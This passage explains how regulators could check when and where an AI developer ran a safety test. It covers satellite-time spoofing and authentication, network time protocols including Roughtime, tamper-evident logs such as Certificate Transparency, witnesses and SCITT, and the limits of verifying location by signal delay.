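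It is often unclear who caused an incident, and sometimes whether one occurred. On 31 August 2025, an aircraft carrying European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen reportedly lost GPS on its way into Plovdiv, Bulgaria. The Commission said the Bulgarian authorities suspected Russia. But the flight-tracking service Flightradar24 said the aircraft had reported good GPS signal quality throughout, and Bulgaria's prime minister later told parliament there was no evidence of jamming.

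The cause was similarly uncertain when the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided near the Strait of Hormuz that June. Ships in the area had been reporting heavy interference with satellite navigation, but the United Arab Emirates' energy ministry blamed a navigational misjudgement by one of the vessels.

Tests of clocks are more informative than incidents because the testers know the right answer. Osman and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory took commercial timing clocks to a 2025 test event run by the US Department of Homeland Security. In 23 runs, the receivers inside the clocks detected jamming six times and spoofing once.

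Even those alarms were not very reliable. According to the report's list of runs, all six jamming alarms came while the testers were spoofing rather than jamming, and the one jamming run set off no alarm. An operator might still have investigated a wrongly labelled alarm, but 16 of the 23 runs produced none. The results apply to particular clocks and software versions, and the manufacturers have since been working on improvements.

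### Galileo's authentication service

Civilian receivers traditionally could not tell a genuine navigation message from a well-made fake. Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) is the first civilian service to address this, according to *Galileo OSNMA* (Fernandez Hernandez, 2025).

Ordinary digital signatures would be the obvious solution, but OSNMA has room for only 40 bits every two seconds in each satellite's signal. A common 64-byte signature would take about 26 seconds to send, and nothing else could use the channel in the meantime. OSNMA therefore signs very little, and relies mainly on short codes and delayed keys:

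1. A satellite broadcasts navigation data and, with it, a 40-bit tag computed from the data and a secret key.
2. The receiver stores the data and the tag, which it cannot yet check.
3. At least 30 seconds later, the system broadcasts the key.
4. The receiver computes the tag for itself and compares it with the stored one.

The receiver must also check that the key is genuine. Galileo makes its keys in advance by repeatedly hashing a secret seed, and releases them in reverse order. The receiver can therefore hash a newly released key to get the older ones, and eventually a root key that Galileo has signed. Nobody without the seed can work out the next key before its release, because that would mean running the hash function backwards.

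The tag commits the sender to the data, and the receiver can check it once the sender releases the key. After that, anyone can use the key to make valid tags for false data, so the receiver must be sure that the data and tag arrived before the key's release. For this it needs a roughly correct clock.

The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024) require the receiver to know Galileo's time to within 15 seconds. A slower mode, which releases keys five minutes later, tolerates an uncertainty of up to 165 seconds. If the uncertainty is larger than that, the receiver must not use OSNMA.

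This requirement is partly circular, because a receiver has to know the approximate time before it can authenticate a signal that it may be using to get the time. A cheap quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts 1.7 seconds a day, so it can use up the 15-second allowance in under nine days. *Crystal Oscillators in OSNMA-Enabled Receivers* (2025) discusses resetting such clocks from a source other than GNSS. In *Time Synchronization of TESLA-enabled GNSS Receivers*, Anderson, Lo and Walter (2024) give algorithms for deciding when an independent clock is safe to use and prove them secure against an attacker who can delay messages. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) showed that attackers can exploit a receiver's weak time synchronisation.

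OSNMA also authenticates only the data in the message, not its arrival time. In the road example, it would confirm the transmitters' stated positions but would not reveal that somebody had delayed both signals. The European Union's guidelines therefore warn that the position and time a receiver computes from authenticated data are not themselves authenticated, and that resetting the receiver's clock from that time is risky.

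Public testing of Galileo's OSNMA service began in November 2021, and the service became operational on 24 July 2025, according to *From Testing to Operations* (2025) by EUSPA, the EU's space programme agency. Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU has needed an OSNMA-enabled tachograph, a device that records driving times. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) also lists timing receivers among the products that use the service. OSNMA helps receivers identify data that did not come from Galileo, but the centre says it does not prevent spoofing or protect against jamming.

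OSNMA can protect a receiver at the time, but a recording of its data does not prove when the recording was made, so regulators should be careful with such recordings. *Improving Galileo OSNMA Time To First Authenticated Fix* (2024) notes that anyone can easily forge earlier material once the key is released. A developer could produce a recording in December that is dated March and has valid tags.

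### Authenticating the ranging signal

To protect the time itself, a system has to authenticate the code that receivers use to measure distance. Galileo is preparing a Signal Authentication Service to do this. One component of its signal will carry an encrypted code that outsiders cannot predict. Receivers will download encrypted pieces of that code over the internet and decrypt them later with OSNMA keys, so they need not store any secrets. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*, internal tests began on 3 December 2025, and the plan was to encrypt the component on all but three satellites within 2026.

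Chimera is a comparable proposal for GPS. *Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS) Fast Channel Chimera Marker Key Package* (Cole and Shah, 2026) describes how it works. The satellite uses a secret key to make small changes, called markers, to its ranging code. The receiver records the signal, gets the key shortly afterwards, calculates where the markers should be, and looks for them in the recording. A slow version would deliver keys through the satellite signal every few minutes, and a fast version would do so over a network every few seconds.

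Chimera is still an experiment. According to SatNews (2025), it is on board NTS-3, a US test satellite that launched on 12 August 2025. Cole and Shah describe an adaptation only as "proposed" for GPS. In their April 2026 briefing, *DOT Liaisons to the GPS Enterprise*, Hansen and Skalski (2026) said the US Department of Transportation was to develop requirements and a strategy for civilian signal authentication. An audit that depends on GPS time today therefore cannot count on authenticated civilian signals from GPS satellites.

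Both designs make it much harder to forge a signal. Replay is still a concern, because a copy of the real signal carries the right markers. But the copy arrives late, and a receiver with an accurate enough clock of its own can detect the delay.

### Antennas, constellations and backup clocks

Some defences work with today's signals. Real satellites are spread across the sky, whereas a single spoofer's signals all arrive from one direction. A receiver with several antennas can measure where each signal comes from and reject those from the wrong direction. Antennas that do this used to be on the US list of controlled munitions, and Hansen and Skalski say that taking them off the list has made civilian use possible.

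Another defence is to compare GPS with Galileo and GLONASS, which exposes an attacker who fakes only one of them. It is weaker against an attacker who fakes all three, as the testers did in most of the runs Osman and colleagues report.

A local atomic clock keeps time when the signal disappears and provides a reference for checking the signal when it is present. A clock with a frequency error of one part in 100 billion drifts by just under a microsecond a day. After a few days, that drift may be too large for a telecommunications network, but it would take roughly 3,000 years to reach one second. For dating a safety test, a broken or misconfigured clock is therefore a more practical concern than drift.

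If a spoofer shifts the time slowly enough, a receiver may mistake the drift for an error in its own clock. But an owner who checks the receiver against a good atomic clock will notice long before the error reaches a minute, and even a quartz clock with a 20-parts-per-million error limits undetected drift to about 1.7 seconds a day. This check works only if the backup clock runs independently of the satellite signal. Many clocks continually adjust themselves to that signal, so they can adopt the false time and keep it after the attack ends.

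Backups therefore need testing too. Martin (2026) warned in *U.S. Space-Based Positioning, Navigation and Timing (PNT) Policy Update* that combining GPS with a bad alternative "makes things worse". Osman and colleagues' programme distributes time over ground networks to give users a source that does not depend on satellites.

### How servers get the time over a network

Most servers have no satellite antenna and get the time by exchanging short messages with a time server, using the Network Time Protocol (NTP). The most trusted time servers connect directly to an atomic clock or a satellite (GNSS) receiver, and others copy the time from them. False satellite time can therefore spread to machines without a receiver, although careful operators compare several time servers and discard any that disagree with the rest.

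NTP uses four times. The client notes when it sends its request (T₁) and when it gets the reply (T₄). The server notes when it receives the request (T₂) and when it answers (T₃). The client then calculates

round-trip time = (T₄ − T₁) − (T₃ − T₂)

clock offset = ((T₂ − T₁) + (T₃ − T₄)) / 2.

Suppose the client sends its request at 0 milliseconds by its own clock. The server receives it at 530 and replies at 531 by the server's clock, and the reply arrives at 61 by the client's clock. The round-trip time is 61 − 1 = 60 milliseconds. The offset is (530 + 470) / 2 = 500 milliseconds, so the client's clock is half a second slow.

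The calculation assumes that both journeys took the same time, 30 milliseconds each. If an attacker delays the reply by 200 milliseconds, the client receives it at 261 milliseconds and calculates an offset of 400 milliseconds instead of 500. The 100-millisecond error is half the added delay. To shift a clock by a minute this way, an attacker would have to delay a message by two minutes, and NTP software ordinarily rejects replies that slow.

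Ordinary NTP traffic has no protection against tampering, so an attacker on the path between client and server can put any date in a message without needing to delay it. Network Time Security (NTS), which the internet standard RFC 8915 defined in 2020, adds this protection. The client first makes an encrypted connection to the server, checks the server's certificate, and agrees on secret keys. Both sides then use these keys to authenticate their NTP messages. The client can confirm that a reply came from the right server, wasn't changed on the way, and answers the current request rather than an earlier one.

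NTS does not prevent delays, so a delay can still cause an error of half its length. Like OSNMA, NTS is also slightly circular, because a client must already know the approximate date to tell whether a certificate has expired. An authenticated server can still send the wrong time.

A limitation of NTS that matters more to a regulator is that the client and server share the same secret keys, so either could have written any given message. If the developer in the Norway dispute shows the regulator a saved NTS reply dated 3 March, the regulator cannot tell whether the time server sent it or the developer made it up. NTS protects an honest developer's clock, but it doesn't give outsiders evidence that a developer is lying.

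### How Roughtime catches a lying server

Roughtime, a protocol that Google engineers introduced in 2016, produces evidence that outsiders can check. Its servers sign their replies with a private key that no client has, and its clients query several servers in a linked sequence.

The client sends a random number to server A. The server returns a signed reply containing that number, the time and a margin of error. The client then hashes A's reply together with a new random number and sends the result to server B, which signs it along with its own time. Nobody could have computed that hash before A replied, so B must have replied after A.

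Suppose A's time is 15:00:00 and B's is 14:00:05, each with a margin of five seconds. B replied after A but gave a time almost an hour earlier, so at least one of them was wrong. If the client continues the sequence with server C and gets 14:00:06, A is more likely to be the one that was wrong. The client can publish all three replies. Anyone with the servers' public keys can check them, and A's operator cannot deny the signature.

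A server whose clock is behind can go undetected if the client queries each server only once. If A's time is 13:00:00 and B's is 14:00:00, the replies are consistent, because the client might have waited an hour between them. The client therefore needs to query A again. A second reply of 13:00:02, linked to B's reply of 14:00:00, exposes the contradiction. Delays by the client cannot make honest servers appear to contradict each other, because an honest server's later reply always has a later time.

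The evidence proves that a server signed a wrong time, but not that its operator meant to. A faulty clock or a spoofed receiver would produce the same evidence. The method fails if all the servers collude or take their time from the same corrupted source. It also requires somebody to run the checks, keep the replies and publish any contradiction.

A Roughtime reply resembles a time-stamping authority's token, but Roughtime clients routinely link replies from competing servers, which makes it risky for any server to lie.

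### How much precision an audit needs

| Source | Typical precision | What an outsider can check later |
|---|---|---|
| GNSS timing receiver | Tens of nanoseconds | Only the owner's records |
| NTP on a local network | Under a millisecond, in ideal conditions | Only the owner's records |
| NTP over the internet | Tens of milliseconds | Only the owner's records |
| NTP with NTS | About the same as NTP | Only the owner's records, because the keys are shared |
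| Roughtime | Seconds | Signed replies from several servers |
| Time-stamping authority | As stated in the token, such as one second | A signed token for a particular file |

The NTP figures come from the European Union's guidelines and are for secured versions of the protocol. Google's engineers aimed for Roughtime to be accurate to within about ten seconds.

Any source in the table is precise enough to separate the test from the release in the Norway dispute, as is an ordinary wristwatch. Precision to the minute would usually be enough even for two events on the same afternoon. Investigators need millisecond precision when they have to order the actions of several machines, for example when one automated system set off another. Locating a machine by signal delay requires even finer precision, because light travels 300 km in a millisecond.

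The most precise sources are therefore not the most useful to a regulator. A microsecond of spoofed time can disrupt a power grid's measurements but makes no difference to a test report. The errors that would matter in a report are hours or months long. The developer can produce those without sending false signals by setting back its own server's clock, as in the Craig Wright case, even if the server's GNSS receiver has OSNMA and several antennas.

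Satellite defences protect an owner from outsiders. A regulator who suspects the owner must also ask who controls the equipment and software between the antenna and the record. The European Union's guidelines recommend measures against tampering with the receiver and antenna, but in an ordinary data centre the developer or its cloud provider would maintain them. Putting clocks inside protected hardware is one attempt to remove that control. A simpler option is for an outside party to date the record using its own clock, provided it also protects that clock from false signals.

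## Tamper-evident logs and the parties who check them

Even with accurate, independent timestamps, a regulator cannot tell how many versions of a report the developer has stamped. A tamper-evident log can help by keeping the records together. People can only add entries to it, and its structure lets others detect whether anyone has later changed or deleted an entry.

A tamper-evident log exposes tampering only if someone checks it. Crosby and Wallach point out that a log's keeper can safely tamper with an entry if they know nobody will ever check it. Log designs therefore differ mainly in who checks them and what the checker has to keep.

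### Hash chains

The simplest design links entries the way Haber and Stornetta linked timestamps. Each new value in the chain is

Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ),

where Xᵢ is the new entry, Cᵢ₋₁ is the previous value and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. The latest value therefore depends on every entry so far.

The toy hash from the Merkle tree example (3 × left + 5 × right, remainder after division by 97) works here too. Starting from 0, the four files in the Norway dispute (12, 45, 70 and 32) give the chain 60, 17, 13, 5. If somebody alters the test results to look better, changing 70 to 71, the chain becomes 60, 17, 18, 20. A regulator who has held the 5 since March will notice the change, but one with no earlier value to compare can't detect it from the new chain, because every sum in it is correct.

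The developer can also drop the last entry. The remaining chain, 60, 17, 13, is valid, and nothing in it shows that a fourth entry existed. A plain chain reveals an edit to one entry that leaves the rest unchanged, but an owner who holds the whole chain can rebuild it or cut off its end.

### Keys that change after every entry

In 1997, Bellare and Yee defined a property called forward integrity: an intruder who breaks in today should not be able to alter yesterday's entries without detection. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, achieve this by adding a secret key to the hash chain. A trusted machine elsewhere also knows the starting key. For each entry, the logging machine does three things:

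1. It adds the entry to the hash chain.
2. It uses the current key to compute a tag on the new chain value.
3. It hashes the key to get the next one, then erases the old key.

An intruder who takes over after entry 500 finds only key 501. Recovering key 500 would require reversing the hash function, so the intruder cannot make valid tags for altered versions of the first 500 entries. The trusted machine has the first key, so it can compute all the others and check every tag. A properly closed log ends with a final entry that has its own tag, so an intruder cannot cut the log short and make it look complete.

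Schneier and Kelsey describe two limits of the method. After the break-in, the intruder controls what the machine writes. Cryptography also cannot stop an intruder from deleting entries. Preventing deletion takes storage that nobody can overwrite, such as a paper printout, and they mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

Schneier and Kelsey also suggest using the method on a computer whose owner might want to "rewrite history". This works only if the owner cannot reach the keys before the software erases them. A developer who controls the machine from the first entry can save the starting key and use it to recompute every later key and tag. To guard against a compromised machine, they propose that several machines regularly record each other's latest chain values in their own logs, so that rewriting one log would contradict the others. In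 the Norway dispute, that would help only if somebody other than the developer ran some of those machines.

### Nitro and the entries that busy machines lose

Later systems moved this protection into the kernel, the core of the operating system. Ordinary Linux logging puts events in a queue before writing them to disk, and an intruder who gains control quickly enough can alter the queue. Signing each event in the kernel as it happens makes such changes detectable, but slows the machine down.

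*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib et al., 2025) identifies weaknesses in two earlier tamper-evident logging systems. KennyLoggings stores its integrity tags unencrypted beside the log entries, so an intruder can delete the most recent entries and restore the tag from before those entries were added. The shortened log then passes the check. QuickLog2 keeps a single tag for a whole batch of entries, so a check can detect that the batch was altered but not where.

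The logging system Nitro keeps a running tag in memory and occasionally saves an encrypted copy, which narrows down where tampering began. Each processor core has its own key and tag, so the cores don't have to wait for one another.

Zhao and colleagues compared the systems on seven heavy workloads, repeating each experiment 30 times. QuickLog2 lost 31% of its log data while compiling the Linux kernel and between 90% and 98% on the other six workloads. Nitro lost at most 2.2%. When the researchers added Nitro's cryptography to eAudit, a fast logger without tamper protection, the combination lost between 10% and 52%, although eAudit alone lost at most 5%. They conclude that designers have to build the cryptography and the logger together.

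| System | Tamper-evident | Log data lost across the seven stress tests |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 31% to 98% |
| eAudit with added cryptography | Yes | 10% to 52% |
| eAudit | No | 0% to 5% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0% to 2.2% |

These tests deliberately overloaded the machines, so an ordinary server should lose far less. But the losses matter to an audit even without tampering, because a log can pass every check and still lack the event in dispute. Speed also improved. QuickLog2 added 16% to 895% to a workload's processor time, and Nitro's overhead was 10 to 25 times lower in the stress tests.

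Like Schneier and Kelsey's method, Nitro guards against intruders but not against a developer's own administrators, who have full access from the beginning.

### The history tree

Crosby and Wallach's log does not rely on an honest keeper. It stores its entries in a growing Merkle tree that they call a history tree, and the keeper signs and publishes the new root after each addition. Outsiders can then demand two kinds of proof. An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log with a given root, and works like the regulator's check on test results in the earlier example. A consistency proof shows that a later log still contains everything in an earlier one, unchanged and in the same order.

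In the earlier example, a regulator ended up holding the root 14, which covered four files. Suppose those files were the first four entries in a log, and four more have since been added, with hashes 20, 51, 8 and 63.

- First new pair: 3 × 20 + 5 × 51 = 315, remainder 24.
- Second new pair: 3 × 8 + 5 × 63 = 339, remainder 48.
- New half of the tree: 3 × 24 + 5 × 48 = 312, remainder 21.
- New root: 3 × 14 + 5 × 21 = 147, remainder 50.

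The keeper publishes the new root, 50, and sends the regulator one number, 21, as the consistency proof. The regulator joins its old root, 14, with 21 and gets 50, so the first four entries must be unchanged. The regulator has confirmed this without seeing any of the eight entries.

If the keeper had changed the test results in the meantime, the old half of the tree would have the root 29 and the new root would be 95. To pass the check, the keeper would need a number that gives 95 when hashed with 14. Such a number is easy to find for the toy hash (it is 30), but finding one for a real hash function is infeasible.

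Proofs are slightly longer when the old log does not fill exactly half of the new tree. If a log has grown from three entries to seven, the keeper sends five hashes. The auditor combines all five to get the new root, then combines only those that cover the first three entries to get the old root.

A tree with 30 levels below the root has room for 2³⁰ entries, or about 1.07 billion, so an inclusion proof in a log of a billion entries needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each. Crosby and Wallach's consistency proofs need at most about twice as many hashes. A proof in a hash chain can't skip entries, so for a randomly chosen entry it would have to cover half a billion entries on average, or 16 gigabytes of hashes.

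A 2009 prototype of a tamper-evident log added 1,750 entries a second on one processor core and spent 83% of its time on signatures. Signing only one root in 16 would have raised the rate to an estimated 17,000 entries a second. The prototype could produce 8,600 proofs a second for recent entries, but only 32 a second for entries scattered across a log too large for the machine's memory.

The history tree can also help when there are several conflicting reports. Whoever submits an entry can attach labels, which the tree's hashes also cover. An auditor who asks for every entry with a given label gets the list and a proof that the keeper has left none out. If the developer had labelled each safety test when it submitted the result, the regulator could count the tests. The proof does not cover tests that the developer labelled as something else or never submitted.

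Labels also let a log's keeper delete events under agreed rules. In one trial, Crosby and Wallach deleted about 98% of a log, keeping only the events from one computer. The remaining hashes were still enough to show that the keeper had deleted nothing it should have kept.

### Certificate Transparency

The largest system of this kind protects websites. When a browser connects to a bank, it checks the bank's public key against a certificate from a certificate authority, a company that browsers trust. In 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. The owners of those sites had no way to see which certificates DigiNotar had issued in their names.

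Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers specified in RFC 6962 in 2013, puts certificates in public logs:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority submits a near-final version to several logs.
2. Each log's operator returns a signed certificate timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, usually 24 hours.
3. The authority includes these promises in the finished certificate.
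4. The operator adds the certificate to the tree and publishes a signed tree head, a signed statement of the root, the number of entries and the time.
5. Monitors, which are services that read every new entry, alert website owners to certificates in their names.

Browsers enforce the system by rejecting certificates that lack these promises. Chrome and Safari have required them for new certificates since 2018, and Firefox has since 2025. An authority can still issue a certificate in secret, but it would be nearly useless for impersonating a site. The developer in the Norway dispute faces no similar enforcement, because a model works just as well if nobody has logged its tests.

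The browser checks the log operator's signed promise to add a certificate to the log, but someone still has to confirm that the operator did so. If the certificate never appears, anyone holding the promise has evidence of the operator's failure.

The logs have become very large. One log on the *Tuscolo CT log* page of Geomys, a company that maintains open-source software, held 1,032,404,185 entries on 1 November 2026, so an inclusion proof in it needs the 30 hashes calculated above. The log takes up about 866 gibibytes on disk, or roughly 900 bytes per entry. Geomys runs five such logs, which together were taking in about 14.5 million entries a day, or 168 a second.

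### Log failures and newer designs

Browsers have stopped trusting several logs, and the known causes are mostly mundane. In November 2016, Google's Aviator log fell behind on submissions and broke its 24-hour promise, so Chrome stopped accepting new promises from it. In May 2020, intruders used a flaw in server management software to reach the machine holding a DigiCert log's signing key, so browsers could no longer rely on anything signed with that key after the break-in.

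DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log failed in mid-2021 because of a single wrong bit, probably caused by a hardware error. The bit changed the stored hash of one certificate, and DigiCert then signed tree heads built on the wrong hash. An outside monitor noticed the mismatch. DigiCert could not repair the log because a corrected tree would have contradicted tree heads that the company had already signed. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* page lists a more recent log that the company retired because of a bug in its log software.

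These cases are good evidence that outsiders detect very small discrepancies. They also show that honest mistakes can end a log, which is why browsers require promises from more than one log. An accident could leave a regulator who relied on a single log unable to check a developer's records.

Operators also close logs on schedule, since each log covers only certificates that expire in a set period. Valsorda (2026), in *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*, announced that a log for certificates expiring in the second half of 2025 had become read-only on 13 January 2026. This causes little trouble for website certificates, which are short-lived. Someone who might need to prove a test result ten years later should keep a copy of the proof and the signed tree head, because the log may be offline by then.

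Operators are now moving to a simpler design. Older logs compute each proof from a database on request, while newer ones publish the tree as fixed files, called tiles, and let the person checking download the relevant tiles and assemble the proof. This works because the hashes in a branch of the tree never change once the branch is full, as Crosby and Wallach had already noticed. Fixed files are also cheap to copy and serve. Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, announced in 2025 that it would shut down its older logs in favour of the new kind.

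Sunlight, the software behind Tuscolo, also adds each certificate to the tree before returning the signed timestamp. The submitter has to wait briefly, but no longer relies on the operator to keep a promise to add the certificate later.

### Split views

A consistency proof compares two roots that the same person holds. An operator who wants to cheat can keep two logs, one with the developer's failed tests and one without them, and show the regulator the second and everyone else the first. Each log is append-only, so it passes every consistency check. This fraud is called a split view, and nobody can detect it until people who have seen different versions compare them.

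The older way to catch an operator who shows different logs to different parties is to compare the signed roots those parties receive. In Crosby and Wallach's design, everyone who adds an entry immediately passes the signed root to auditors, who demand consistency proofs between the roots they collect. If no proof can connect two signed roots, they are evidence against the operator. Publishing every root in one public place, as Haber and Stornetta did in a newspaper, has the same effect, and anchoring roots in Bitcoin is a modern variant. Comparison raises a privacy problem for browsers, because sharing which certificates a user has seen also reveals which sites the user visits.

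Witnesses compare a log's roots before users rely on them. Each witness stores the last root it signed for each log. When the operator presents a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof from the old root to the new one and signs only if the proof is valid. It also refuses to sign a different root for a log of the same size. According to transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* (2025), these co-signed roots can protect users against split views. Users don't need to contact one another, because the witnesses' signatures accompany the proof.

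The protection depends on how many signatures a user demands. Suppose there are 15 witnesses and users accept any root with ten signatures. Two conflicting roots would need 20 signatures between them, so at least five witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness never does. If users accepted seven signatures, the operator could get one root signed by seven witnesses and the other signed by seven different ones without corrupting any of them.

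A co-signature has a limited meaning, because a witness that has just started watching a log has not checked its earlier history, and witnesses don't read the entries. Möller, writing on the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that logs signatures, suggested treating a co-signature as evidence that the log has published an item in a way that is hard to "un-publish". Monitors still have to check whether the item should be there.

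Witnessing was only partly deployed in 2026. According to transparency.dev, a site about these logs, Google's team was running staging (trial) witnesses while it prepared one for production. Geomys writes in *The Navigli Staging Witness* that its own trial witness has "decent odds of encountering bugs", and the witness's monitoring does not page anyone when the service fails. IPng Networks runs both staging and testing witnesses, and its testing witness already has a post-quantum ML-DSA key. ArmoredWitness is a small dedicated device with open hardware and software, and transparency.dev reports that custodians hold 15 of them. A regulator could therefore find witnesses for a new log of AI records, but would have to ask who is committed to running each one and for how long.

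### Rekor

Software suppliers use the same kind of log. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, runs a public log called Rekor, where developers and automated build systems record signed information about the files they release. Sigstore's *Rekor* page gives an availability target of 99.5% for the public log, which allows almost 44 hours of downtime a year.

A redesigned version, Rekor v2, came out in October 2025. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* explains that the new log uses tiles and that its operators periodically start a fresh log and freeze the old one. Rekor v2 batches submissions, so a user waits a few seconds for an inclusion proof, which the user should keep with the signed file. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* adds that yearly logs limit the work of monitoring and that tiles are efficient to read in bulk.

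Two of the changes in Rekor v2 affect how useful an entry is as evidence. The log shows that an entry is public and permanent, but it no longer returns a signed time, so the user's software gets one from a separate time-stamping authority. Rekor v2 also does not store attestations, the signed statements about how somebody built or tested a file. An auditor can use the log to confirm that a statement is the original, but only if someone has kept a copy.

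Sigstore added witnessing to the new version, v2, on 10 November 2025, according to its *Releases* page. Most users do not benefit yet, because Sigstore dropped its plan to make v2 the default and now says that its public service will use v1 by default "for the foreseeable future". Switching to v2 would break older software, as will the move to post-quantum signatures, so Sigstore may prefer to disrupt its users once instead of twice.

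### SCITT

Rekor is one project's service, but the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, has designed a general framework called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues) describes it as generalising Certificate Transparency to signed statements of any kind.

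In the Norway dispute, the developer would sign its test report and send it to a transparency service, the framework's name for a log operator. If the report were secret or too large, the developer could sign and submit a hash of it instead. The service checks the signature, applies its published rules for accepting statements, adds the statement to the log, and returns a receipt containing an inclusion proof. The regulator can check the receipt offline and accept receipts from several services for the same statement.

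The framework also requires the service to record its acceptance rules, and any later changes to them, in its own log. Auditors must be able to repeat the checks the service made on each statement. Everyone with access must see the same sequence of statements, and Birkholz and colleagues let each service choose a data structure that guarantees this.

Every statement names its issuer and its subject, so the regulator could ask for everything the developer had registered about one model. But the issuer chooses the subject's name, so a developer could register a model's good results under one name and its bad results under another, unless the service's rules or the regulator's own checks tied the names to the hash of the model's weights.

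The architecture became a proposed standard, RFC 9943, in June 2026. A companion, the IETF's *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (2026), defines the receipt format. In late November, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page showed that the standard interface for submitting statements was in the final editing queue. A receipt format for one kind of ledger was due for review on 17 December. The page also listed 39 related documents, many of them about recording what AI agents do. Almost all were individual proposals, which anybody can submit, so they are a sign of interest rather than of agreement on how to keep such records.

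### Why a false entry can stay in a log

Birkholz and colleagues write that transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable". Crosby and Wallach likewise accept that a malicious client can insert garbage, which their log then protects like any other entry. If the developer invents the scores in its test report and logs the report on 3 March, the regulator will still get a valid inclusion proof, a valid consistency proof and a full set of witness signatures. The developer cannot later replace the report, which is useful if the fabrication is discovered some other way.

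Certificate Transparency exposes false entries because the people harmed by them can recognise them. A bank knows which certificates it ordered, so it can spot a false one when a monitor shows it the list. However, an outsider who reads a developer's log entry for a model's evaluation score has no independent knowledge of what the model scored.

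## Proving location by measuring signal delay

Outsiders can measure roughly where a machine is, even though they cannot check a model's logged score. No signal travels faster than light, so a machine that replies quickly to a message must be close to the sender. The owner of a satellite receiver can report a different position from the one the receiver calculated, but a regulator that times replies can rely on its own clock.

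A year later, nobody can measure how long a reply took on 3 March, so the regulator in the Norway dispute would need a measurement recorded at the time by a party it trusts.

### The speed-of-light limit

A landmark is a server at a known place that measures the round-trip time to a device. Suppose the landmark sends a question and gets the reply after time T, and the device needs at least time p to prepare its answer. The signal then spent at most T − p travelling there and back. If it travels at speed v, the distance d to the device is

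d ≤ v × (T − p) / 2.

This gives only an upper limit, because cables bend and equipment along the route holds messages up.

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, so a one-millisecond round trip with no processing time allows 150 km each way. Glass slows light to about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 100 km in ordinary optical fibre. If a landmark in Oslo measures a one-millisecond round trip to a machine over fibre, the machine is within about 100 km of Oslo. That rules out Frankfurt but not Sweden, because part of the Swedish border is less than 100 km from Oslo.

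The machine's owner can always add delay. Holding each reply for two milliseconds turns a one-millisecond round trip into three and raises the limit on the machine's distance from 100 km to 300 km. To look nearer, the machine would have to reply before the question arrived, which landmarks prevent by requiring each reply to include a fresh random number from the question. Delay can therefore prove that a machine is near a landmark but not that it is far from one.

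The limit is only as accurate as the values of v and p. If the landmark subtracts 0.5 milliseconds for processing and the machine needs only 0.1, the limit over fibre comes out 40 km too low, so subtracting nothing is safer. Radio signals in air and light in hollow fibres travel at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, so a landmark that assumes ordinary fibre could underestimate the maximum distance by a third if the owner has installed a faster link.

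### Distance bounding and accomplices

Processing time matters most at short range, where one microsecond corresponds to 150 metres. In 1993, cryptographers introduced distance bounding for cases such as a locked door, where the door's computer needs to know that a person's electronic card is within a few metres. The card has no time to compute a signature during the measurement, so the protocol does the slow work before and after it:

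1. The card chooses a secret random bit for each round and sends the door a commitment to all of them.
2. In each round, the door sends a random bit. The card immediately combines it with that round's secret bit and returns the result, and the door times the reply.
3. The card opens its commitment and signs a record of all the rounds.

A card that is too far away would have to reply before receiving the door's bit, so it would be right only half the time. Its chance of getting 20 rounds right is about one in a million.

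The technique also defeats an accomplice who stands at the door and relays messages to a card in another city, because relaying adds delay. It fails if the card's owner gives a copy of the key to the accomplice, who can then answer without contacting the card. The measurement shows only that a device with the key was nearby. In the Norway dispute, a small computer in Oslo with a copy of the machine's key could answer every question while the safety test ran in another country.

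### Why colluding devices can fake a position

A single landmark gives only a distance, so finding a position takes several. *Position Based Cryptography* (Chandran, Goyal and colleagues, 2009) proved that even several landmarks cannot verify a position if cheaters work together. In the paper's standard model, signals travel at the speed of light and the landmarks, called verifiers, coordinate in secret. The device being tested has no secret key, so its position is its only credential. The cheaters may put devices anywhere except the claimed position, and those devices can communicate covertly.

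Suppose verifiers A and B are 600 km apart, and a device claims to be halfway between them. Each verifier sends half of a question at time zero, and the answer depends on both halves. Signals travel 300 km per millisecond, so an honest device receives both halves after one millisecond, and its answer reaches A and B one millisecond later.

Now suppose nobody is at the midpoint, but one accomplice is 150 km from A and another is 150 km from B, which puts them 300 km apart. Each receives the nearer verifier's half of the question after 0.5 milliseconds and forwards it to the other accomplice, where it arrives at 1.5 milliseconds. Both accomplices then have the whole question, so each works out the answer and sends it to the nearer verifier, where it arrives at exactly two milliseconds.

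Chandran and colleagues extend this to any number of verifiers and any series of messages. In their attack, an accomplice sits on the straight line between each verifier and the claimed position, and all the accomplices are the same distance from that position. Each accomplice forwards what it hears to the others, with a delay where necessary, so that they all have every message at the same moment. If light takes time α to travel from an accomplice to the claimed position, the accomplices have each message α later than an honest device would. Their replies take α less time to reach the verifiers, so they arrive on time.

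Harder questions don't stop accomplices from faking a location, because the accomplices only have to calculate what an honest device would. The attack works even if they cannot break any encryption. Hiding some of the verifiers doesn't prevent it either, at least when the accomplices learn whether each attempt passed.

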